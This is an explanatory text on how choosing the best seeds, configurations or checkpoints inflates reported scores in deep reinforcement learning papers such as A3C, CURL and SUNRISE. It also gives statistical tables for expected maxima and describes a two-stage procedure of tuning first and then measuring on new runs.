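Figures in the same paper can select runs differently, so each figure needs its own check. The A3C paper's plot of learning speed compares DQN with four new algorithms, of which A3C was the best, on five Atari games. DQN's curve averages five runs that differ only in their seeds, so poor runs lower the average. For each new algorithm, Mnih and colleagues ran 50 learning rates drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the curve averages only the best five runs. This favours the new algorithms. Other plots in the paper average the three best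 learning rates instead.

The paper's main table, which covers 57 Atari games, does not use the top-5 rule from the earlier plot, so that rule is no reason to distrust it. Mnih and colleagues tuned the learning rate and one other setting on six games, then used a single configuration for all 57. They also scored the final network weights, so any baseline scored at its best checkpoint had an advantage over A3C. The version of A3C with a memory averaged 623.0 percent of human performance, against 463.6 percent for Prioritized DQN, the best earlier method in the table. Its median over games was 112.6 percent, below Prioritized DQN's 127.6 percent. The six tuning games are among the 57, so the results may still reflect a little selection.

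The IMPALA paper also uses more than one selection rule. Espeholt and colleagues used fixed hyperparameters for individual Atari games, but for a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, they reported each architecture's best score from searches or populations of 24 agents. The plots of these results count only one agent's experience. According to the caption, the total is that amount multiplied by the number of agents, so the reported result used 24 times as much data as the axis shows.

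### A learning curve that no agent followed

Jaderberg and colleagues averaged the "top-3 jobs at every point in training", where a job is one run. They ranked the runs again at every point, so the start and end of a curve may come from different sets of three runs.

Suppose one run scores 80 halfway through training and 20 at the end, while another scores 30 and then 90. A curve that plots the best score at each point rises from 80 to 90, even though the first agent collapsed and the second started slowly. Such a curve hides instability that someone planning to train the algorithm would want to know about. Choosing the best runs by their final return, as Espeholt and colleagues did, at least produces a curve made of the same runs throughout.

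The UNREAL paper treated A3C the same way. On Labyrinth, a set of mazes and laser-tag games, UNREAL reached 87 percent of human performance and A3C 54 percent. The paper also plotted the final score of every run, sorted from best to worst, and found UNREAL less sensitive to its settings. That plot is better evidence than the top-3 curves because it includes every run.

On Atari, UNREAL averaged 880 percent of human performance, with a median of 250 percent, and Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that it surpassed both A3C and Prioritized Dueling DQN. Their search covered only UNREAL, a version without pixel control, and A3C, so a reader has to look up how Prioritized Dueling DQN's score was produced before accepting that comparison. If that score came from one configuration for all games, it is at a disadvantage against UNREAL's best three of 50 on each game.

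### What an equal rule can and cannot settle

Espeholt and colleagues drew 24 combinations of settings in advance and used the same 24 for every algorithm on five single tasks. IMPALA did better than A3C on the average of the best three runs. They also plotted the final scores of all 24 combinations in order, and IMPALA scored higher than A3C over a larger number of them.

The same paper uses a top-3 average to compare ways of correcting for the outdated experience that arises when many processes collect data at once. On one laser-tag task, the proposed correction, V-trace, scored 31.3, compared with 5.0 for no correction, a gap that would be hard to explain by luck in the choice of three runs. Espeholt and colleagues count V-trace as the best method on three of the five tasks, but on one of these it beat the runner-up by 43.8 to 43.7, which is a tie when each score is an average of three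 selected runs.

All four papers plot every run from at least one search, so a reader can partly undo the selection. In a sorted plot of 24 final scores, the median lies halfway between the 12th and 13th points. The top-k average describes a rare outcome if the plot drops steeply after three or four very high points, and a common one if the plot has a long flat stretch instead.

### Four seeds out of forty

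In the Atari game Skiing, the player skis downhill through gates, and the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the episode, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which actions were wrong. Raposo and colleagues found that IMPALA alone failed to learn the game. With their method added, it reached human performance in 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, which they believed to be the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach that level.

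Raposo and colleagues mention the "four best seeds per agent" in the caption of their main figure. The supplement gives the total number of runs, which is 40 for the agent with synthetic returns. These runs differed in more than their seeds, because a random search gave each one its own learning rate and other settings. The search ranges were narrow, though, and the learning rate, for example, varied by less than a factor of four. The paper also mentions further tests in which runs with similar settings still differed considerably, so luck probably played a large part in which four runs scored best.

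A user who repeats the search has a one in ten chance per run of matching the top tenth. By the 1 − q^n rule, seven runs give a better than even chance, and 22 runs give a 90 percent chance. The figure of 25 times fewer steps compares the new agent's fastest runs with Agent57's best seed and leaves out the steps used in the other runs. A user who has to train seven agents to get one good one needs about 28 percent of Agent57's steps instead of 4 percent, so the reduction falls from 25 times to less than four.

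Raposo and colleagues acknowledge "substantial seed variance and hyperparameter sensitivity" and plot all 40 runs. But they stopped the less promising runs early, presumably to save computation, so the plot can't show whether some of those would have recovered. The experiment establishes that an agent of this kind can solve Skiing, but the four curves don't show how reliably.

### CURL and the best of ten evaluations

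Selection is much harder to detect when the paper doesn't describe it. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) proposed a method that helps an agent learn from few images by training it to recognise when two random crops come from the same screen. On Atari 100k, they added this method to Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), a descendant of DQN with settings chosen for short training.

The evaluation looks better than most. An earlier version used three seeds, and the published one used 20 because scores on this benchmark vary so much. The evaluation sections describe the mean score of those 20 seeds after 100,000 steps, and an appendix lists every seed's score. CURL's median human-normalised score was 17.5 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for DER, and CURL scored higher on 19 of the 26 games.

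Asking the four questions about CURL reveals two smaller selections. The caption of the hyperparameter table lists the same settings for every game, but the text gives a much lower weight on the new learning task for four of them. That is a per-game choice, though it affects only those four. The other selection works against CURL, because where earlier papers reported different scores for SimPLe (a rival method) or for human players, Srinivas and colleagues used the highest score for each game.

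The main problem is that CURL's reported scores were the maximum over ten evaluations during training, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who ran CURL's released code. The mean over 20 seeds was therefore a mean of 20 maxima. Taking the maximum raises a score because the highest of ten evaluations probably includes some lucky episodes, and because the agent's real ability goes up and down during training and the maximum comes from near a peak. Averaging over more seeds doesn't correct this, because every seed's score is too high.

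To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues scored the baseline, DER, under both their standard rule and CURL's. The standard rule scores a run by its average return over 100 episodes after training ends. Under CURL's rule, DER scored far above the published results for CURL. The change of rule affected the scores more than the difference between the two algorithms did. With 100 runs of each algorithm on every game, all scored by the standard rule, they found strong support for DER being better than CURL, the reverse of the published ranking.

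Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find released code for DER, so they wrote their own version. They set it to learn from the rewards of the next ten steps, as two later algorithms do, instead of 20. This change may explain some of DER's lead over CURL's published score, but it can't explain the gap between DER's own scores under the two rules, which shows the effect of taking a maximum.

Other papers besides CURL have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues list the original DQN paper, the Agent57 paper and an earlier paper by Agarwal among those that report the highest evaluation score during training.

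### SUNRISE and a setting that does nothing

*SUNRISE* (2020) also built on DER. Its agent uses several networks to estimate the value of each action, and favours actions with a high average estimate or a lot of disagreement between the networks. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the paper reported the maximum score over eight configurations for each game, with three runs of each.

To measure how much this rule would help an untuned algorithm, they applied it to DER with a dummy hyperparameter, a setting that has no effect. The eight "configurations" were therefore identical, so their scores differed only by luck. DER's score still rose enough to explain a lot of SUNRISE's improvement over it.

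The scores printed in the CURL paper allow a small version of this test. All 20 runs on each game used the same configuration. The table below splits the first 18 runs into six groups of three, as if each group were a different configuration, and gives each group's average human-normalised score on two games.

| Runs | Frostbite | Assault | Average of both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
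| 4–6 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 7–9 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 10–12 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 13–15 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 16–18 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| All 20 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The average over all 20 runs is 0.49. Choosing the best single group for both games, runs 1 to 3, gives 0.59. Choosing separately for each game gives 0.38 on Frostbite and 0.92 on Assault, an average of 0.65. That is about a third higher than the 20-run average, although no tuning took place. Two games are a small sample, and Frostbite scores vary a lot, so the increase would be different on the full benchmark. A reader who saw only the winning groups might also conclude that the two games need different settings.

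SUNRISE's eight configurations actually differed, so choosing among them may also have brought some real improvement. The dummy setting measures only the gain from luck.

### Warning signs

- The caption mentions "best seeds", "top runs" or "best models", or a curve averages fewer runs than the researchers trained.
- The "seeds" also differ in their learning rates or other settings.
- The reported scores come straight from a hyperparameter search, with no new runs of the winning configuration.
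- Some games have their own hyperparameters, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.
- A score in the results table is higher than the end of the matching learning curve, which suggests a maximum over checkpoints.
- A learning curve never falls, although single runs of the algorithm are known to be unstable.
- The baseline's scores come from another paper, with no word on how its authors evaluated the agent.
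- The new algorithm had a search on every game, while the baseline kept its default settings.

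## Calculating how much selection raises a score

When a paper reports the best of several scores, a reader can roughly estimate how much selection raised it from the number of candidates the researchers chose from and how much the scores vary by chance. The estimate needs no new training and works best when scores follow a normal distribution. A reader who has the individual scores can estimate the increase directly from them, without assuming a normal distribution.

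### Why the highest score is too high

A run's score is the algorithm's true mean plus luck, which may be good or bad. Luck averages out to zero over many runs, but not in the highest score, because lucky runs are more likely to score highest.

Suppose each run scores either 50 or 70 with equal probability, so the true mean is 60. The best of two runs is 70 unless both score 50, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 65. The best of three averages 67.5. If the runs score 40 or 80 instead, the true mean is still 60, but the best of two averages 70. The excess over the mean therefore grows with the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

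In statistics, a multiple comparison procedure is any process that produces several candidates, gives each a noisy score and keeps the highest. The winner's score is biased upward. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) apply this reasoning to "seeded models", trained agents that each come from one particular configuration and seed. They say the bias grows with more models, more variable performance, and fewer or shorter test episodes.

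Ranking the models by their mean score doesn't prevent selection from inflating the winner's score, because a mean over a limited number of episodes is noisy too. For example, take ten equally good policies whose episode returns have a standard deviation of 100. An average over 10 episodes has a standard deviation of about 32, and the best of the ten averages can be expected to be about 49 points above the policies' true mean. With 100 episodes per policy, the excess falls to about 15 points.

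The bias can be hard to notice because each score is sound on its own. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that has one adjustable setting. Each setting's validation error is an unbiased estimate of its true error, but the validation error of the best-performing setting is biased. The same bias arises with a "test set" if somebody used it to choose the winner.

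### Expected maxima for normally distributed scores

If scores are normally distributed, the average best of N runs is the true mean plus c(N) standard deviations, where c(N) depends only on N. c(N) has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its value for every N up to 200. For five sample sizes, the table gives c(N), the standard deviation of the best score, and the average 95th percentile computed by linear interpolation, all in standard deviations of a single run.

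| Runs | Average best score, above the mean | Standard deviation of the best score | Average interpolated 95th percentile, above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.46 | 1.55 |

For an algorithm with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of five runs averages 71.6 and the best of 50 averages 82.5. A researcher who takes the best of 50 for one algorithm and the best of five for an identical one should expect a gap of about 11 points.

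For other values of N, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation c(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which holds up to N = 10^8. At N = 1,000 it gives 3.24. The first few runs raise the average best score the most, and going from 50 runs to 1,000 raises it by only about one standard deviation.

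The true 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, however many runs a researcher makes. The last column of the table shows that the interpolated estimate is well below 1.645 with few runs and rises towards it with more, so a paper with 20 runs has a small advantage over one with five. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 from ten runs and about 0.2 even from 100.

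The same approach works for top-k averages. *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a university table, lists the average position of every rank for samples of up to 39. (Its entry for the best of three, 0.34628, is a misprint for 0.84628.) The top three of ten runs lie 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, an average of 1.07. The top three of 24 runs average 1.56 standard deviations above the mean. A top-3 average is less extreme than a maximum, but it still describes unusually good runs.

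### Two comparisons between identical algorithms

Comparing an algorithm with itself shows how much of a published gap could come from the scoring rule alone. In both examples below, the "new" algorithm and the baseline are identical, with a true mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

In the first comparison, the researchers report the best of 20 runs for the new algorithm and the mean of five for the baseline. Over repeated experiments, the reported score averages 78.7 for the new algorithm and 60 for the baseline, so the new one appears 31 percent better. The gap exceeds 10 points in about 90 percent of experiments, and the baseline scores higher in less than 1 percent.

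Adding tasks makes the false result look more certain. If the researchers do this on 26 games and average the results, the gap stays at 18.7 points, but the chance variation around it shrinks from about 7 points to 1.4. An ordinary confidence interval would then easily exclude zero, because it accounts for chance variation but not for selection.

In the second comparison, the researchers try eight configurations with three runs each and report the one with the highest average. Agarwal and colleagues say the SUNRISE researchers did this for each game. An average of three runs has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or 5.8. If the settings make no difference, the highest of eight such averages is expected to be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean of 60, which gives the new algorithm an expected score of 68.2. Selection therefore raises the score by 8.2 points, or 0.82 standard deviations of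 a single run.

In general, choosing the best of H equally good configurations with R runs each inflates the score by c(H)/√R standard deviations of a single run:

| Configurations tried | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

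Halving the inflation takes four times as many runs per configuration. Averaging before selecting still reduces it a lot, since the single highest of the same 24 runs would lie 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.82 for the highest configuration average.

Choosing once for the whole benchmark helps even more. If the researchers pick a separate winner for each of 26 games, the inflation in the overall average stays at 0.82. If they pick the one configuration with the highest average over all 26 games, it falls to about 0.16, because each average already contains 78 runs. (This assumes that the normalised scores vary equally on every game.)

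### Estimating the best of k from actual scores

If all the scores are available, the average best of k runs can be estimated without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. *Show Your Work* does this with the same rule as the 1 − q^n calculation. If one run scores x or less with probability F(x), the best of k runs does so with probability F(x)^k.

Let x(1) to x(n) be the n observed scores, sorted from lowest to highest. A share i/n of them are at or below x(i), so i/n is a natural estimate of F at that score. The best of k then falls at or below x(i) with probability (i/n)^k, and at or below the next score down with probability ((i − 1)/n)^k. The difference is the probability that x(i) itself is the best. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives:

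Average best of k = the sum over i of x(i) × [(i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k]

At k = 1 every score has weight 1/n, and the result is the ordinary mean. With ten scores and k = 2, the weights rise from 0.01 for the lowest score to 0.19 for the highest, in steps of 0.02. For the invented algorithms A and B, the estimates are:

| k | A | B | A, unbiased version | B, unbiased version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
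| 1 | 59.1 | 52.4 | 59.1 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 63.4 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 64.3 | 87.3 | 64.9 | 90.5 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 92.7 | 66.0 | 95.0 |

A leads by 6.7 points for a single run, but B leads by 9.3 points for the best of two.

The first two columns are slightly too low on average, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves. The formula treats the k runs as draws with replacement, so it can draw the same run twice, and a duplicate can't raise the maximum. The unbiased version averages the maximum over every set of k different runs. With ten scores and k = 2, it averages the maxima of 45 pairs. In general, x(i) gets the weight C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

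In simulations with 30 scores, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* found that the unbiased formula's estimates varied more from sample to sample than the biased formula's and had a larger average squared error. In a test on two real text classifiers with 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased formula also picked the worse classifier more often. The paper therefore recommends the biased formula. However, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* found a case with 25 trials in which the biased estimates, averaged over many samples, put two classifiers in the wrong order for every k from 20 to 25.

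The two versions differ most when k is close to n, the number of runs, where the data provide little information for either. At k = n, the unbiased version returns the highest score observed. It is safer to keep k well below n, and neither formula is informative for k larger than n. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed scores, are also unreliable here. With 50 scores and k = 20, intervals meant to contain the true average best score 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time.

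Both formulas also require independent draws from one distribution. Runs that differ only in their seeds meet this requirement, as does a random search over configurations, but a search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration does not.

### How spread can reverse a ranking

A loses its lead under top-3 averaging because B's scores vary more. A's top-3 average is 64.7, which is 5.6 points above its mean, and B's is 90.7, which is 38.3 above its mean. These increases are 1.2 standard deviations for A and 1.1 for B, both close to the 1.07 that the normal distribution predicts. But B's standard deviation is 34.7 points and A's is 4.7, so taking the top-3 average adds about seven times as many points to B.

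Giving both algorithms the same number of runs and the same scoring rule cancels out the effect of selection only if their scores have equal spreads. For normally distributed scores, the more variable algorithm overtakes the other once c(N) times the difference between their standard deviations exceeds the difference between their means. If the less variable algorithm leads by 5 points on the mean and the standard deviations are 10 and 14, the order changes at the best of six runs. With equal means and the same standard deviations, the more variable algorithm would appear to lead by 7.5 points at the best of 20. Clary and colleagues warn that this kind of selection will often choose the model with the highest variance instead of the one with the highest expected score.

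B is better for a user who keeps the best of several runs, and Ivković and colleagues count greater variability as an advantage in stochastic optimisation. But a paper would be wrong to present B's lead as evidence that a typical run of B scores higher, because B's mean is lower.

Differences in spread also help explain why rankings can change with the tuning budget. In *Show Your Work*, logistic regression had a higher expected best accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to 10 configurations, but a lower one for larger budgets. The network's scores varied more, partly because some of its configurations really were better, so a user who tunes it with a large budget can expect to get the higher accuracy.

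### Skewed and two-peaked scores

Scores in deep reinforcement learning often don't follow a bell curve. Agarwal and colleagues plotted 100 runs of DER, the baseline for CURL and SUNRISE, on each of 26 Atari games. On most games the distribution was skewed, had a heavy tail (as on Frostbite) or had several peaks (as on Hero). The next table shows how far the best of N lies above the mean for five distributions, again in standard deviations of a single run. The distribution with a long right tail is exponential, so most scores are low and a few are very high. The one with a long left tail is its mirror image. In the last two columns, each run either succeeds or fails.

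| Runs | Normal | Long right tail | Long left tail | 10% of runs succeed | 70% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 1.84 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.60 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.65 |

If scores have a long right tail, selection raises the reported score more than it would under a normal distribution, particularly with many runs. This is likely in a game with no practical limit on points, where a rare run finds a strategy that the others miss. A long left tail has the opposite effect. If most runs come close to a task's maximum return and a few fail, even the best of 50 can't be far above the mean.

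When the score distribution has two peaks, the inflation depends on how often runs succeed. If 70 percent of runs succeed, five runs are almost certain to include a success, and further runs add almost nothing. If only 10 percent succeed, the inflation grows quickly between five and 20 runs, because a batch of five often contains no success while a batch of 20 usually does. For two-peaked distributions, the share of successful runs is more informative than a mean and a standard deviation.

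The normal figures can fail when scores bunch at both ends instead of tailing off, as B's do. They give 72.0 for B's best of two, close to the unbiased estimate of 73.1, but 105.8 for its best of ten, well above any score B achieved.

For any score distribution with a finite standard deviation, the best of N independent runs is on average at most (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 1.33 standard deviations for five runs, 2.06 for ten and 3.04 for twenty. A larger gap between a best-of-N score and a mean is unlikely to come from selection alone, if the standard deviation is well known. An estimate from three or five runs can be far too small, especially if the distribution has two peaks and the runs all missed one of them.

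The mean can also be a poor reference point. Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms with ten seeds on five Atari games and played 100 games with each trained model. On Q*bert, the scores of individual models of A2C, a close relative of A3C, had two peaks. The mean of 2,425 fell between them, where few games ended.

### Checkpoints from the same run

The figures so far assume independent candidates, but checkpoints from one run share most of their luck. If the run found a good strategy early, all its later checkpoints benefit. Picking the best one can exploit only the variation they don't share.

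If every pair of checkpoints has the same correlation r, the unshared part of each score has a standard deviation of √(1 − r) times the total, and the inflation shrinks by the same factor. For ten checkpoints, it falls from 1.54 standard deviations at r = 0 to 1.09 at r = 0.5 and 0.69 at r = 0.8. In practice, nearby checkpoints are more alike than distant ones, so a single r is only an approximation.

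The same reasoning applies to a paper that keeps the best of ten checkpoints for each of eight configurations. If each configuration has one run, the configurations do not really differ, and scores from the same run have a correlation of 0.8, the highest of the 80 scores lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The figure would be 1.42 for eight independent scores and 2.43 for 80.

If the researchers save the network from the best checkpoint, they keep any part of the gain that reflects a better policy, but not the part that came from lucky evaluation episodes.

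### When the candidates really differ

Configurations usually differ in quality, so selection tends to pick a better one, and the winning score is less inflated than it would be if all were equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied the same problem in business decisions, where a manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value is disappointed on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Its figures for the size of the disappointment came from a faulty simulation, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The corrected figures below are for three candidates, and the first two columns are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

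| Gap between neighbouring true values | Inflation of the winner's score | Probability that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct value. Even when the best candidate wins almost three times out of four, its score is inflated by half a standard deviation. If each score is an average of three runs, a gap of 1 in this table equals 0.58 standard deviations of a single run's score.

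Subtracting the inflation for identical candidates, such as 0.82 standard deviations for eight configurations with three runs each, lowers a published score too much if the configurations differ, and nobody knows their true differences. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that in most settings of interest, no estimator of the best candidate's true mean is unbiased in every case. It also points out that the direction of the error matters. If an estimate that tends to be too low still beats the baseline, a reader can be much more confident that the tuned algorithm is better.

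## Tuning first, then measuring on new runs

Researchers can avoid having to estimate the inflation by training the winning configuration again. The new runs had no influence on the choice, so their luck averages out to zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the search space, the number of configurations and the runs per configuration for every algorithm, including the baselines.
2. Run the search and pick a configuration by a rule written down beforehand, such as the highest mean over three runs.
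3. Discard the scores from the search.
4. Train the chosen configuration again with seeds that the search did not use.
5. Report all of the new runs, and only those.

Patterson and colleagues call this a two-stage approach in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it much better than the common practices of reporting scores from the search itself or tuning by hand.

### Twenty equally good configurations

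Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations with three runs each. All 20 have a true mean of 50, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10. The c(H)/√R formula gives an expected average of about 60.8 for the winner's three runs, but its new runs will average 50. The search did no better than picking a configuration at random, and the researcher can see this only from the new runs.

It may seem wasteful to discard three good runs of the winner, but keeping them brings back part of the inflation:

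| Runs behind the reported score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The winner's 3 search runs | 60.8 |
| 3 search runs and 5 new runs | 54.0 |
| 3 search runs and 30 new runs | 51.0 |
| New runs only | 50.0 |

Selection can also affect the score after the search. If the researcher gives the top five configurations 30 new runs each and reports the best of the five, the expected score is 52.1. This is a sensible way to choose a configuration, but the winner then needs another set of new runs to measure its score.

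When configurations differ, tuning also brings a real gain. Suppose the 20 true means are spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The winner then scores 71.6 on average in the search and 66.2 on new runs, so about 16 of the apparent 22 points of improvement are real. The best of the 20 configurations has an average true mean of 68.7, higher than 66.2 because the search sometimes picks a different one.

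Patterson and colleagues see this as a drawback of the two-stage approach. The new runs give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but they tend to underestimate the score of the best configuration in the search. A hundred new runs also produce a narrow confidence interval that doesn't account for the chance that the search picked the wrong configuration. A paper needs to allow for both problems if it claims to have found the algorithm's limit, but not if it claims only that the chosen configuration scores 66.

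They propose a way to include the uncertainty in choosing a configuration that takes less computation. For each configuration with N runs, the researcher draws N runs with replacement, averages them, and keeps the highest average across configurations. Repeating this many times shows how much the tuned score would vary between searches. However, each repetition still reports the winning score, so the inflation remains. If the 20 equal configurations in the example had ten runs each, the ordinary winning average would be about 55.9 and the resampled one about 58.1, because resampling adds more noise. Scoring each winner on the runs left out of its resample would remove the bias.

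### What to settle before the search

New runs remove the luck of the tuning runs from the reported score, but a larger search still finds better configurations. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of configurations for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, the first could be tested with six values, and the second with three values of one hyperparameter and two of the other, for six combinations. With automatic tuning software, each algorithm should get the same number of search rounds, training steps and seeds.

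They also advise widening the search range if the best value lies at its edge. The search space is then no longer fixed, but this doesn't bias the final score as long as the new runs come after all the tuning. The baselines should get the same extra tuning.

Researchers often neglect to tune the baselines because they know their own algorithm better. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, a simple agent called DeepQ looked much better than DQN on LunarLander. DQN's settings came from a different task, and its score improved a lot after retuning.

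The selection rule can also change which configuration ranks first. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compares several step sizes for DQN on Cartpole. A step size of 2^−10 gave the highest best-case scores, 2^−9 the highest mean, and 2^−7 the best protection against failure. A researcher who chooses a rule after seeing all three results has three chances to find a flattering one.

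### Thirty configurations, then thirty new runs

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example of the procedure in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*. They studied streaming agents, which learn from each step as it happens and then discard it. They claimed that existing algorithms fail under this restriction even after tuning, while their own family of algorithms, Stream-X, succeeds.

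The revised version of the paper tries 30 configurations of each baseline on every task, using 50 simulated-robot tasks for some baselines and 58 Atari games for the others. One or two of the 30 are default settings, and the rest are drawn at random. The paper runs each configuration three times and scores each run by its average return over the last tenth of training. It discards any configuration with a run that diverges, meaning that the run's numbers grow out of control. For each task, it then selects the remaining configuration with the highest average score.

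Elsayed and colleagues then trained each winner in 30 independent runs and reported the results of those runs. The new runs were also longer, at 5 million steps instead of 2 million on the robot tasks and 200 million frames instead of 12.5 million on Atari. Reporting only the new runs removes the error in the winning three-run average, which would have been 1.18 standard deviations too high if the 30 configurations had been equally good.

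On the robot tasks, the search used 180 million steps per task for each baseline, and the new runs used 150 million. On Atari, the final runs were 16 times as long as the search runs, and the search took only about a sixth of the total. Short search runs save computation, but they can favour configurations that learn fast early and then stall.

The baselines' median scores stayed close to random play even though they had a separate configuration for each task, while each Stream-X algorithm used one configuration throughout. This advantage strengthens the conclusion that the baselines fail. Patterson and colleagues recommend favoring the baselines in this way, because it is much harder to show that an algorithm fails at every setting than to show that another succeeds at one.

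The new algorithms had some tuning too. Elsayed and colleagues developed them on five of the 50 robot tasks, so those five are a weaker test than the other 45. For Atari, they used MinAtar, a set of simplified games, to choose the settings before running the full games for the first time.

The reference line for what ordinary agents with stored experience can achieve still involves a little selection. For each robot task, it uses the score of whichever algorithm did better, PPO or SAC. Each average covers 30 runs, so luck raises the line only slightly, but no single algorithm reached that level across the tasks.

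Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, used a much larger search for a related algorithm, AVG. They tried 300 configurations of each method on five robot tasks, with ten seeds per configuration and 2 million steps per run. The best configuration for each task then got 30 runs of 10 million steps. The search used 20 times as many steps as the final runs. If all the configurations were equally good, the winner's average in the search would be about 0.9 standard deviations too high. This is less than in the search by Elsayed and colleagues, because averaging over ten seeds reduces the error more than the larger number of candidates increases it.

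The study by Vasan and colleagues also shows how much a claim that a method fails depends on the search space. An older method, IAC, did poorly even with the best of its 300 configurations. When they added the normalisation and scaling steps that AVG uses, which the original search had not included, IAC performed about as well as AVG on most tasks.

### One setting for each task or one for all

In most cases, Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting the best configuration for each task. They accept it when the aim is to find out how well a new algorithm could perform with near-ideal settings, for example because a later version might set them automatically. In many real applications, such as cooling a data centre, nobody can try dozens of settings on the live system, so a score tuned separately for each task is a poor guide to how the algorithm would perform there.

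Their benchmark paper proposes one configuration for all tasks, in a procedure called the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS). First, every configuration gets a few runs on every task. The researchers convert each score to the share of all runs in the experiment that scored lower on that task, so 0.25 means that the run beat a quarter of them. They average these shares over the tasks, pick the configuration with the highest average, and train it again with many new runs on each task. (The converted scores depend on which algorithms and settings are in the experiment, so they aren't comparable between papers.)

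To test the method, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs of every configuration. This gave them a reliable ranking of the algorithms. They then drew small samples from the data to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned for each task separately, and counted how often a paper got the order of the four algorithms wrong:

| Runs per configuration | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
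|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One reason for the errors is that three runs often give a poor estimate of a configuration's mean score. With its default settings, DQN on Cartpole scored around 20 in about 70 percent of runs and around 250 in the rest, for a mean of about 89. With three runs, there is a 34 percent chance that all of them score around 20, which makes the configuration look worthless. There is a 22 percent chance that at least two score around 250, which gives an estimate about twice the true mean or more.

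With CHS, three search runs per configuration followed by 250 new runs of the winner gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers. This took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for separate tuning with ten runs. The comparison is a little uneven because the error rates in the table are for single tasks, while the CHS result is for the average over six. CHS's rankings on single tasks were less consistent. But for claims about the whole benchmark, pooling the tasks makes the choice of configuration much more reliable, since each configuration's average contains 18 runs instead of three.

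Using one configuration for all tasks lowers the scores, in some simulated papers by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ looked reliable on all six tasks when tuned separately for each, but with a single configuration it did worse than random play on CliffWorld and LunarLander. Single-configuration scores are useful to someone who wants to apply the algorithm to a new task without tuning it, while an engineer who will tune for one task learns more from the separately tuned scores.

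Many Atari papers tune on a few games and then use the winning configuration for every game. Patterson and colleagues simulated this by choosing two of the six tasks at random for tuning. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two were chosen, even with 100 runs per configuration. Tuning on all six tasks with three runs gave far more dependable rankings. Results from six small tasks can't establish what happens when papers tune on five of 57 games, but they suggest spending a limited budget on more tasks before more seeds.

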